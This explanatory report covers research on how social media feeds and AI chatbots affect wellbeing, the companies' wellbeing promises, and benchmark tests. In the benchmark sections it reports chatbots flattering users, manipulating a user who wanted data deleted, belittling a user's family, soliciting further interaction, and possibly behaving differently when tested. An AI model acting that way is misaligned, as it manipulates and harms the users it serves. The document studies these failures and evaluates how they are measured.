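- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations of Democrats or Republicans.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value.
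- *Add News* inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers combined the five feeds for their main results, as they had planned. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this measure, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 100. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

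Wellbeing did not change detectably. Participants completed the WHO-5, a short questionnaire on how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations (standard error 0.019), with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.040 to +0.034. By the last survey, in January 2025, participants had used the new feeds for three to four months.

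Users' experience of the platforms got slightly worse. An index of the Neely Center's four questions about good and bad experiences fell by 0.038 sd. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for the fall in hostility. Stray and colleagues had planned to examine ten main outcomes. If none had truly changed, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result as strong as the one on hostility about a fifth of the time, and at least one as strong as the one on experience under 2% of the time.

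The *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* feeds caused most of the decline, at −0.068 and −0.064 standard deviations. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge paper *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about political opponents may simply be depressing, and acknowledges that the feeds had no real cycle of user testing. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, which only reordered what users would have received anyway, reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations with no significant change in experience.

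Four of the five feeds were meant to reduce polarization, and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The experiment therefore shows that feeds designed for civic purposes didn't noticeably improve wellbeing as a side effect. A feed designed to help people sleep, or to show them fewer things they regret watching, might do better.

### Hidden likes, timers and breaks

Instagram's option to hide like counts was meant to reduce the comparison invited by seeing how many people liked someone else's photo. Users still saw the photos and the lives they appeared to show, and hiding the counts reduced reports of negative comparison by only 2%, with no measurable effect on general wellbeing.

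Only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, according to a 2021 internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case. When Instagram hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. If hiding the counts reduces negative comparison by 2% among people who use the setting, the voluntary version reduces it by about 0.014% across all users and the default version by 0.7%. A company that enforced the setting would overrule the nearly two thirds of users who switched the counts back on.

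Screen-time tools face a similar problem of uptake. *Digital Addiction* is still the best randomized evidence. Its limit tool cut app use by 22 minutes a day but did not clearly improve wellbeing, even though researchers had guided people through the setup. A dashboard does less, since it only shows people how long they have spent. The control group already predicted its use fairly accurately, which suggests that many people would learn little from seeing a total, although these participants had been answering surveys about their use.

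Break reminders can also be designed to increase long-run engagement rather than wellbeing. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, note that users usually have to set up reminders themselves, and propose a system that learns when to suggest breaks. In their model, good recommendations lead a user to request new items faster, but frequent use reduces her interest, which recovers during breaks. The system chooses breaks to maximize her long-run rate of requests.

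Suppose that recommendations, when a user's interest is full, speed up her requests four times as strongly as her pace naturally decays. In the model's steady state, she makes a third more requests if the system answers half of them with a suggested break than if it never suggests one. She sees a third fewer items, because half her requests now bring only a reminder. The company's measure of engagement improves, but whether she is better off depends on what she does with the breaks. Saig and Rosenfeld tested the system on simulated users generated from real ratings, so their results can't show whether the breaks made anyone better off.

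### What happens when people quit

Experiments that remove a product test a much larger change than a redesigned feed or a time limit. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly chose which of 2,897 people, recruited through ads, would deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They knew less about the news and were less polarized, and their subjective wellbeing improved. Stanford's *Tuning out* describes the emotional effect as meaningful but smaller than other studies had suggested.

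Participants also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. The researchers saw this as a sign that addiction, or a failure to foresee how their wants would change, may lead people to use Facebook more than they otherwise would. Facebook responded by quoting another line from the study, that social media "fulfills deep and widespread needs", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford-NYU study finds emotional and social benefits of disengaging from Facebook*. People may value a product and still use too much of it.

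*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment, run with Meta before the 2020 presidential election, on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so everyone knew the study was about quitting. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

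An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 sd for people who quit Facebook and 0.041 sd for people who quit Instagram. The Instagram result no longer met the researchers' threshold for significance after they corrected for the many outcomes in the wider study. Averaged on the original answer scales, the effects are equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 sd on average, so six weeks without Facebook had a little over a fifth of that effect.

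In the phone data, quitting an app reduced total phone use only slightly or not at all, which complicates the usual argument for time limits. People who quit Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day on their phones, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who quit Instagram moved all of the freed time to other apps. Since their phone use didn't fall, any improvement from quitting Instagram probably reflects a difference between Instagram and the apps that replaced it.

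Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those willing to quit for $25 a week may have been the ones who benefited least from staying. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble ordinary users, but weighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure. Participants also knew which group they were in and may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

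Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes filings by American school districts that are suing Meta. According to the filings, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on "Project Mercury" and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then ended the project and internally dismissed the findings as a product of the "existing media narrative" about the company.

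Fast Company reports that Meta's Andy Stone implied the disappointment was over the study's failure to rule out expectation effects. At least one employee disagreed at the time, writing in a message quoted by Firstpost that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". The sentence quoted from the internal documents gives the direction of the effects but not their size. The findings are consistent with the two published experiments, but they can't show how much of any improvement came from participants' expectations. The school districts also chose the passages to support their case.

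### Why the effects of ranking are so small

Public evidence suggests that ranking changes typically move wellbeing and other broad outcomes by less than 0.05 sd within one to six months. Much of that evidence comes from experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which tested changes such as a chronological feed. Stray and colleagues describe the results as null effects on political attitudes, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about wellbeing. The table compares the more direct evidence.

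| Change | Compared with | Time before the survey | Effect on wellbeing or mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Earlier ranking | 6 months | No difference found |
| Five alternative feeds | Platforms' own ranking | 3–4 months | −0.003 sd |
| Payment for using social apps less | No payment | 3 weeks | +0.09 sd |
| No Instagram for 6 weeks | 1 week without it | 6 weeks | +0.041 sd |
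| No Facebook for 6 weeks | 1 week without it | 6 weeks | +0.060 sd |

The studies used different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The payments in *Digital Addiction* appear to have helped users more than quitting Facebook did, perhaps because they covered several apps and left users fewer others to switch to. But the index in *Digital Addiction* also included concentration and distraction, which accounted for most of the improvement.

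If removing Facebook entirely improves mood by 0.060 sd, a new ranking formula has limited room to help. A feed that achieved a third of that improvement would raise mood by 0.02 sd. The test of the five feeds would have needed about seven times as many participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. Participants also had little exposure to the new feeds. They actively used the three platforms on their computers for about 8.5 minutes a day, less than 1% of their waking hours, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones.

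A redesigned feed could, however, improve wellbeing more than quitting does, because people who quit lose Facebook's benefits as well as its harms. Suppose the harms lower users' wellbeing by 0.15 sd and the benefits raise it by 0.09 sd, which gives the net loss of 0.06 sd. A feed that halved the harms and kept all the benefits would raise wellbeing by 0.075 sd, more than quitting would. Neither of the feed changes in the table came close to that, but the designers of the five alternative feeds were not trying to improve wellbeing.

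### What a null result leaves open

For these users and this amount of use, the confidence interval from the test of the five feeds excludes an average gain above 0.034 sd, a little over half the gain from quitting Facebook. It doesn't exclude a smaller gain or loss, and effects could be larger in some groups even if the average is near zero.

A different gap comes from spillovers, the effects that one user's feed has on other people. Let a be the effect on a user of changing her own feed, and b the effect on her of changing everyone else's. If a share s of the other users have the new feed, and the effect on her grows in proportion to s, then:

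Difference the experiment measures = (a + b × s) − (b × s) = a

Effect of giving the feed to everyone = a + b

The spillover affects both groups equally, so it cancels out when they are compared, however many people take part. Suppose a new feed rewards calmer posts, with a direct effect of a = 0.01 sd and a spillover of b = 0.05 sd at full launch. An experiment would report 0.01, while a full launch would improve wellbeing by 0.06. This is one reason the team behind the five feeds expects larger effects on polarization if a platform adopts them. Less polarized people share less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians might write differently if the ranking rewarded it.

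Spillovers can also be harmful. When Facebook surveyed its users about the 2018 change, nearly everyone outside the holdout group had the new ranking. If publishers had responded by writing angrier posts to attract comments, people in the holdout group would have seen many of those posts too. Wellbeing could then have fallen equally in both groups, and the survey would have found no difference between them. Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers say they are sensitive to ranking in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture.

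The deactivation experiments have the same limitation. Someone who quits Instagram alone may miss the plans her friends make there, but if her friends quit too, they would all have to make plans somewhere else. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could differ if many people left at once.

Facebook opened to one college after another in 2004 and 2005, reaching whole groups of friends together. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used that rollout and found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. Their result can include spillovers within a college, but it doesn't measure the effects of ranking, because Facebook had no news feed at the time. To measure the spillovers of a new feed, a platform would have to randomly assign whole communities, such as towns or schools, to either the new feed or the old one. It would then have a few hundred communities to compare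 instead of millions of users, which would make an effect of 0.02 sd even harder to detect.

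## What have AI developers promised about user wellbeing, and can it be checked?

Outside researchers could test new feeds because a browser extension can reorder posts on a user's own computer. But nobody outside OpenAI can retrain ChatGPT, so anyone who wants to know what the company optimizes it for has to start with what the company says. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published positions on users' wellbeing.

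### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. The company said it judges success by whether users get done what they came for and whether they return. It also announced changes to the product. During long sessions, ChatGPT would show a pop-up asking whether it was a good time for a break. It would respond to questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" by asking questions and helping the user weigh the pros and cons, instead of giving a direct answer. More than 90 physicians had helped OpenAI write scoring guides for long conversations, and the company promised an advisory group of experts.

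OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced that adults using ChatGPT would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI would notify if the user might need support. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by then. The update also announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no results. OpenAI already had a Council on Well-Being and AI, but the update does not give the council any power to stop a release. Much of the post concerns lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, which a California court had just brought together in one proceeding.

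Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its assistant, Claude, to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It lists wellbeing among five things Claude should attend to when helping someone, along with the person's immediate request, deeper goals, unstated standards and autonomy. Claude should avoid flattery, and should not encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while encouraging other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

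The two companies assume different theories of wellbeing. If the widower opens a chatbot at midnight to be soothed, the soothing version succeeds by OpenAI's first measure, because he leaves having done what he came for. Anthropic's test is closer to an informed-desire theory, because it depends on whether he would endorse his reliance after thinking about it. But Anthropic also writes that it wants people to leave their conversations "feeling better off", and a flattering assistant could achieve that.

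### Which promises can outsiders check?

Some of these promises are statements of intent, which no test can prove false. Others are rules for the model's behaviour, which outsiders can check by writing test conversations. If a developer publishes an evaluation, outsiders can try to reproduce its figures. A metric used to make launch decisions matters most to users, but outsiders need access to the company's records to check it.

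| Promise | Kind | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the goal isn't to hold attention | Statement of intent | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT helps with major personal decisions but doesn't make them | Rule of behaviour | Replies to test questions |
| Anthropic: Claude doesn't foster reliance that people wouldn't endorse | Rule of behaviour | Replies in clear cases |
| Anthropic: its reports on new models disclose where Claude falls short of its intentions | Published evaluation | The reported results, but not what the reports omit |
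| OpenAI: new tests simulate long conversations about mental health | Evaluation, announced without results | Results, if OpenAI releases the conversations and scoring rules |
| OpenAI: success means users finish what they came for and return | Company metric | Nothing without internal data |
| OpenAI: qualitative concerns can block a launch even when A/B tests look good | Launch rule | Nothing without internal records |

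Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent and make violations easier to identify, but it generally prefers to train for good judgement, which can adapt to unusual cases. For example, it fears that if Claude were trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, it would learn to put covering itself ahead of the person's needs. That may be right, but an outsider could quickly check whether Claude follows this rule, while reasonable people can disagree about whether it showed good judgement.

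Anthropic's constitution also says that if a company builds a product on Claude and instructs it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, Claude should generally comply, even if a user asks. Anthropic adds that some of its specialized models don't fully fit the constitution. A person who talks to Claude through another company's app may therefore get less support than the constitution describes.

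Published evaluations have a different weakness because the company chooses what to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that developers now establish how good their models are mainly through press releases and blog posts that highlight selected benchmarks. A company whose model improved on five wellbeing tests and got worse on five others could publish only the five gains without saying anything false.

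Laws can be easier to check than promises. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours after that, that they are talking to software. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and AI Governance* (2026). Anyone can test compliance by timing the notices. OpenAI's break reminders, by contrast, have no fixed interval, and the company says it will keep adjusting when they appear.

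### Does it pay to help people?

OpenAI argues that its interests match its users' because if ChatGPT helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will keep subscribing. The argument is strongest where users can tell whether they got help. For example, a programmer whose code keeps failing will cancel. A flat monthly fee also gives the company little reason to lengthen conversations, since every extra reply costs it money.

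The argument is weaker when successful help makes the product less necessary. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month. The widower renews the soothing chatbot with a probability of 95% each month, and the one that urges contact with a probability of 85%, because he needs it less as he sees more of his friends. On average he makes 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 payments for the soothing version and 1/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7 for the other, so the company earns $400 from the first and about $133 from the second. The second version could still earn as much if, out of gratitude, he brought in two new subscribers who each stayed as long as he did. The company's accounts would not show that he left because he was better off.

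Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based prices and retention targets reward continued interaction, even when less would be better for the user. Advertising has a similar effect, since longer conversations leave room for more ads.

Users can also push a company towards warmth. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) reports that protests against GPT-5's colder tone led OpenAI to partly restore the previous model within 24 hours. It argues that friendliness drives engagement and revenue for chatbots as it does for social media. The protests don't show which model was better for people. Someone who had lost a source of comfort would have a real complaint, but so would someone who had become dependent on it. OpenAI had reason to restore the model whether it wanted to listen to these users or protect its number of daily users.

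### Outside tests

Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation, released a test called HumaneBench in late 2025. The test scores models on eight principles, such as respecting users' attention and fostering healthy relationships (Rumage, *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, 2025). The researchers tested 15 models on 800 scenarios under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to follow the principles, and instructions to disregard them. In one scenario, a teenager asks whether to skip meals to lose weight.

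Without special instructions, all 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria. Ten (67%) became harmful when told to disregard people's wellbeing, according to ForkLog. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well. When a simulated user told GPT-4o about wanting to delete their personal information, the model replied that the data made their conversations "unique and tailored just for you".

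The researchers meant the hostile instructions to imitate how a lonely or dependent user might steer a model, but few lonely people order a chatbot to ignore their interests. A company building a companion app could give that order in instructions its users never see. The results are therefore better evidence of what such a company could get a model to do than of what happens in ordinary conversations. Rumage also mentions DarkBench, which measures how readily models use "dark patterns", or manipulative design.

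In October 2026, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues published a much larger test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. It combines criteria from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench, into 809 metrics, each describing one behaviour. A model passes 460 of them by showing a helpful behaviour, such as inviting users to reason for themselves, and the other 349 by avoiding a harmful one, such as discouraging contact with friends.

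For each of the 809 metrics, a language model wrote three scenarios, each in a teenage and an adult version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user for up to six turns and applied pressure at set points. In one scenario, a learner asks which of two courses to take, then stresses that the enrolment deadline is close. A third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations (809 × 3 × 2 × 10).

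| Model | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Harmful behaviour avoided, all benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 55.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% | 47.1% |
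| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% | 32.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 25.8% |

The models differ far more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. On the metrics taken from HumaneBench, they showed helpful behaviour 64.4% of the time and avoided harmful behaviour 34.0% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with the original HumaneBench results because the conversations and scoring differ.

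Some of the lowest scores concern relationships. Models avoided soliciting further interaction in one of 60 conversations (1.7%) and avoided pet names and endearments in eight of 60 (13.3%). The first figure may overstate the problem, because the judge could have counted an ordinary closing offer of more help as soliciting. On another set of criteria, about intruding on users' planning, every model failed every time, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say the scoring needs an audit before these failures are attributed to the models.

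Single conversations are easier to compare with the companies' rules. In one, a simulated user was choosing between a stable but stagnant job and a better one in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a framework for comparing them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." OpenAI said ChatGPT would leave this kind of decision to the user. But the researchers reached Terra through the developer interface, without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI adds in ChatGPT, so the conversation doesn't prove that ChatGPT breaks the rule.

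In another simulated conversation, a student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline for a psychology paper. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay and called it "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations. Whether writing the essay breaks Anthropic's rule on reliance depends on the student. Someone who wants to become a psychologist would probably regret the help, while someone who only needs to pass a compulsory course might endorse it on reflection.

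### How far can the scores be trusted?

The judge in ImpactBench was also one of the models under test. It came second, just behind the other model from the same company. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked outside experts to check a sample of its verdicts, and it agreed with the majority of them in 83.3% of cases. If both had guessed at random they would have agreed about half the time, so the judge achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over chance:

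κ = (0.833 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67

Random mistakes by the judge would mostly make the models look more alike than they are, but a judge that favoured its own family of models could change the ranking. The ranking also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. When they all count equally, Luna falls from second to fourth place at avoiding harm.

The experts also disagreed with one another. On four HumaneBench criteria that several of them scored, pairs gave the same verdict 44% to 73% of the time. They disagreed most about whether a model had helped a user learn step by step. A better judge model can't fix this, because there is no agreed verdict for it to match.

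In other outside tests, people talk with the models. For mPACT, from the company Mpathic, trained psychologists hold longer chats with the models, using scenarios in which clinicians have planted both obvious and subtle signs of risk. Leading AI developers also pay Mpathic as a consultant, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Common Sense Media (2025), which advises families on media, worked with a Stanford laboratory to assess ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and judged them unsafe for teenagers' mental health support. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a more careful way to collect ordinary people's ratings of models, and criticizes popular leaderboards for relying on self-selected users who vote after brief chats. Better sampling would make such ratings more representative, but they would still measure people's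 preferences, which favored the sycophantic GPT-4o.

### What a simulated conversation can show about a life

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they measure a model's behaviour as a proxy for its effects on people. A model passes if it encourages a simulated widower to accept a dinner invitation, but the test can't show how a real widower would react. He might go, or he might feel that even the chatbot wanted to be rid of him. Similarly, passing a test of support for autonomy doesn't show that users become more autonomous. Six turns also can't reproduce processes that take months, such as growing dependence or the loss of a skill.

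The failure rates don't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use either. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, and their experts rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they reviewed. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which could make the results better or worse than in ordinary use.

Simulated conversations are better for exposing faults than for proving benefits. If a developer claims that its model never belittles a user's family, a single transcript can refute the claim, such as the one in which Gemini 3.7 Flash told a user who felt unheard by her sister that it was more responsive than "a flawed human conversation". But even many transcripts of good replies couldn't show that the user and her sister will get on better.

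To find out whether the scores predict anything about people's lives, a developer could randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant with different scores and survey them some months later. If the higher-scoring version left people no better off, the benchmark would be measuring only how well the assistant behaves in conversation. Only a developer, or researchers working with one, can run this experiment on a product that people already use.

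### A well-being mode

Anderson and colleagues want developers to make a promise that is easier to hold them to. They propose that every provider of AI assistants offer at least one opt-in mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. The proposal covers when to measure success, whose interests count, and how the assistant should behave.

To show why it matters when replies are rated, they give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, but rating each reply on its own would miss this. They suggest several remedies. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, though as with ImpactBench, someone still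 has to show that those features lead to better lives. The others base the reward on predicted or actual outcomes, such as regret, and take more work because someone has to collect those outcomes first.

The mode would limit harm to people outside the conversation. When a man complains about his brother, for example, the brother's interests would count too. Developers would also check whether the assistant challenges some groups of users more than others.

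The assistant would have to give a short reason whenever it disagreed with the user. It would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or reliance on the assistant for everyday decisions. If it noticed one, it would first slow down and point it out, and suggest outside help only if that failed.

Critics could object that this is intrusive. An assistant can notice that someone is losing sleep only if it tracks when and how she talks to it, and follow-up surveys collect even more data. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement must be voluntary, minimal and private. They add that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits the effects. That comparison is fair for surveys, but it doesn't answer the worry about monitoring, because a company can count return visits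 without examining what anyone said.

Another objection is that developers could change the product around the model instead of its training, for example by adding break reminders or giving the model different instructions. That would be quicker and easier to reverse. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep undermining such additions. Their reply gets some support from April 2025, when OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's instructions but still had to withdraw the update.

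Others may prefer to keep general-purpose assistants as they are, because most people want help without a lecture. The proposal accommodates them by making the well-being mode opt-in, but this may be its greatest weakness. Hardly anyone turned on Instagram's option to hide like counts. The users who would gain most from a well-being mode may be the least likely to turn it on, particularly if they are happy with an assistant that agrees with them.

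The mode would at least make a company's claims easier to audit. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose whether they optimize each mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. They also want providers to repeat the same tests after every major update and publish whether the new model has become more affirming.

Low uptake would make the benefits hard to measure in the usual way. Suppose 5% of users turn the mode on and it raises their wellbeing by 0.1 sd. The average gain across everyone offered it is then 0.005 sd, which would again take about 628,000 survey respondents per group to detect. A developer could instead study only the people who ask for the mode, giving it to a random half at once and asking the others to wait three months. That would take about 1,570 respondents per group. The result would apply only to people who wanted such a mode, and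 they may be quite unlike the users whom a soothing chatbot harms most.

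## How do chatbots affect emotional reliance and wellbeing across their users?

Tests with simulated users show how a chatbot behaves, but not what happens to people who talk to it for months. One worry is emotional reliance, which means depending on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that harms relationships, obligations or wellbeing. By this definition, the widower who talks to a chatbot every evening is reliant only if it leads him to neglect his friends, his duties or himself. Researchers study reliance by running classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on conversations, surveying users, and doing experiments that change how people use chatbots.

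### Looking for reliance in conversations

Working with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI ran classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions to look for signs of empathy, affection or support. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the vast majority of conversations contained none. The researchers also surveyed some users and linked their answers to features of their conversations. Emotional conversations were a large part of ChatGPT use for only a small group, even among heavy users of voice mode. People in that group were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

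Linking users' conversations to their survey answers helps because each leaves something out. The widower's conversations might include an affectionate goodnight every evening without showing whether he had dinner with friends first. Researchers can ask about the dinner in a survey, but he may not remember, or want to admit, how he talks to the chatbot.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how common emotional reliance is. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT. The company's guide for classifying conversations separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI called the analysis initial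 and warned that the numbers could change materially. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

A weekly share doesn't show how long the attachment lasts. Over a year, 0.15% of users are affected if the same people appear every week, but nearly 8% would be if different people appeared each week. The two percentages also don't show how much of these users' conversation is emotional. If they send messages at the average rate, about a fifth of their messages show signs of attachment, but if they send five times as many, only 4% do.

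Platformer hoped for updated data within a year to show whether changes to the model had made these problems rarer. OpenAI wrote about its mental health work again in February 2026 and gave a new count of weekly users, but no new estimate of attachment.

Estimates also depend heavily on how researchers define and measure emotional use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. When users had to pick one main reason for using it, 11.8% chose companionship. But 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Of the 237 who donated conversations, 92.9% had at least one that the researchers' models classified as companionship. The 11.8% figure is probably too low, because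 many people have several reasons. The 92.9% figure may be too high, because a love scene can be part of a story rather than a relationship, and users chose which conversations to donate.

Personal conversation is much rarer on general-purpose assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. It also cites Anthropic's study of how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship as evidence that social uses are a small fraction of the total.

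### Why a rare condition is hard to count

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of attached users that it flags. Its specificity is the share of other users that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that 0.15% of users are truly attached, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90%. Among a million users, 1,500 are attached, and the results depend on specificity as follows:

| Specificity | Attached users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of all users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
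|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 0.23% | 57% |
| 99% | 1,350 | about 10,000 | 1.1% | 12% |

Only about one in eight of the users flagged by the less specific classifier is attached, even though both classifiers sound accurate. This is because 998,500 of the million users are not attached, and wrongly flagging 1% of them produces about 10,000 false alarms, while only 1,500 users are attached. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of real cases. It does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers in its post.

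A company that knows both numbers can correct its estimate:

True share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the more specific classifier, this gives (0.00235 − 0.001)/0.899, or 0.15%, which is correct. But if the specificity is really 99.85%, the classifier flags 0.285% of users, and a company that still assumes 99.9% will report 0.21%. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity therefore raises the estimate by more than a third.

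The classifier's true error rates are also hard to measure. To learn how many attached users it misses, reviewers have to read the conversations of users it didn't flag. In the example, only about one in 6,650 of those users is attached, so reviewers would have to read thousands of people's private conversations to find a single missed case. OpenAI let no human read the 40 million interactions it analyzed, which protected users' privacy but ruled out this kind of check.

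Errors can also accumulate across messages. Suppose a classifier checks every message, wrongly flags one in 10,000, and counts a user as attached if it flags any of her messages. An unattached user who sends 100 messages a week has a 1% chance of being counted, and one who sends 1,000 has a 9.5% chance. Heavy users would look more attached than light users even if nobody was attached. Requiring several flagged messages would reduce this error but would miss attached users who seldom mention their feelings.

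The errors matter more when the company acts on individual flags than when it estimates a rate for the whole population, because it can correct the estimate but can't tell which flags are wrong. If ChatGPT used the less specific classifier and urged every flagged user to spend more time with other people, about seven unattached users would get this advice for every attached one.

OpenAI's post also reports improvements in the model's replies, which it measured separately from how many users are attached. The company estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that fell short of its rules on emotional reliance by about 80% in ordinary use. On deliberately difficult conversations, automated graders judged 97% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 50% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies.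 The baselines differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the clinicians found the smallest improvement. Across the mental health categories they reviewed, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

One of OpenAI's model answers shows why they might disagree. A user says he prefers talking to AI over real people. The reply tells him that he deserves connection with others too, but then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier or better. Platformer objects that this question invites a dependent user to keep talking and to compliment the chatbot. But a therapist might ask the same question to find out what he is missing elsewhere.

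### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people seek out chatbots?

In the Character.AI survey, people who mainly wanted companionship scored lower on a six-question index of life satisfaction, feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Among people who used chatbots with equal intensity, the estimated difference was −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). Zhang and colleagues call their coefficients standardized, but the model's intercept of 4.57 suggests that this difference is in points on the answer scale, so it can't be compared directly with effects in standard deviations.

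A gap like this can appear even if chatbots have no effect, because loneliness may lead people to use chatbots rather than the other way around (reverse causation). Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely and 5% of the others start using a chatbot for company. Its users are then 60 lonely people and 40 others, so 60% of users are lonely, compared with 16% of non-users. Even if the chatbot then helped a quarter of its lonely users stop being lonely, 45% of its users would still be lonely, nearly three times the share among non-users.

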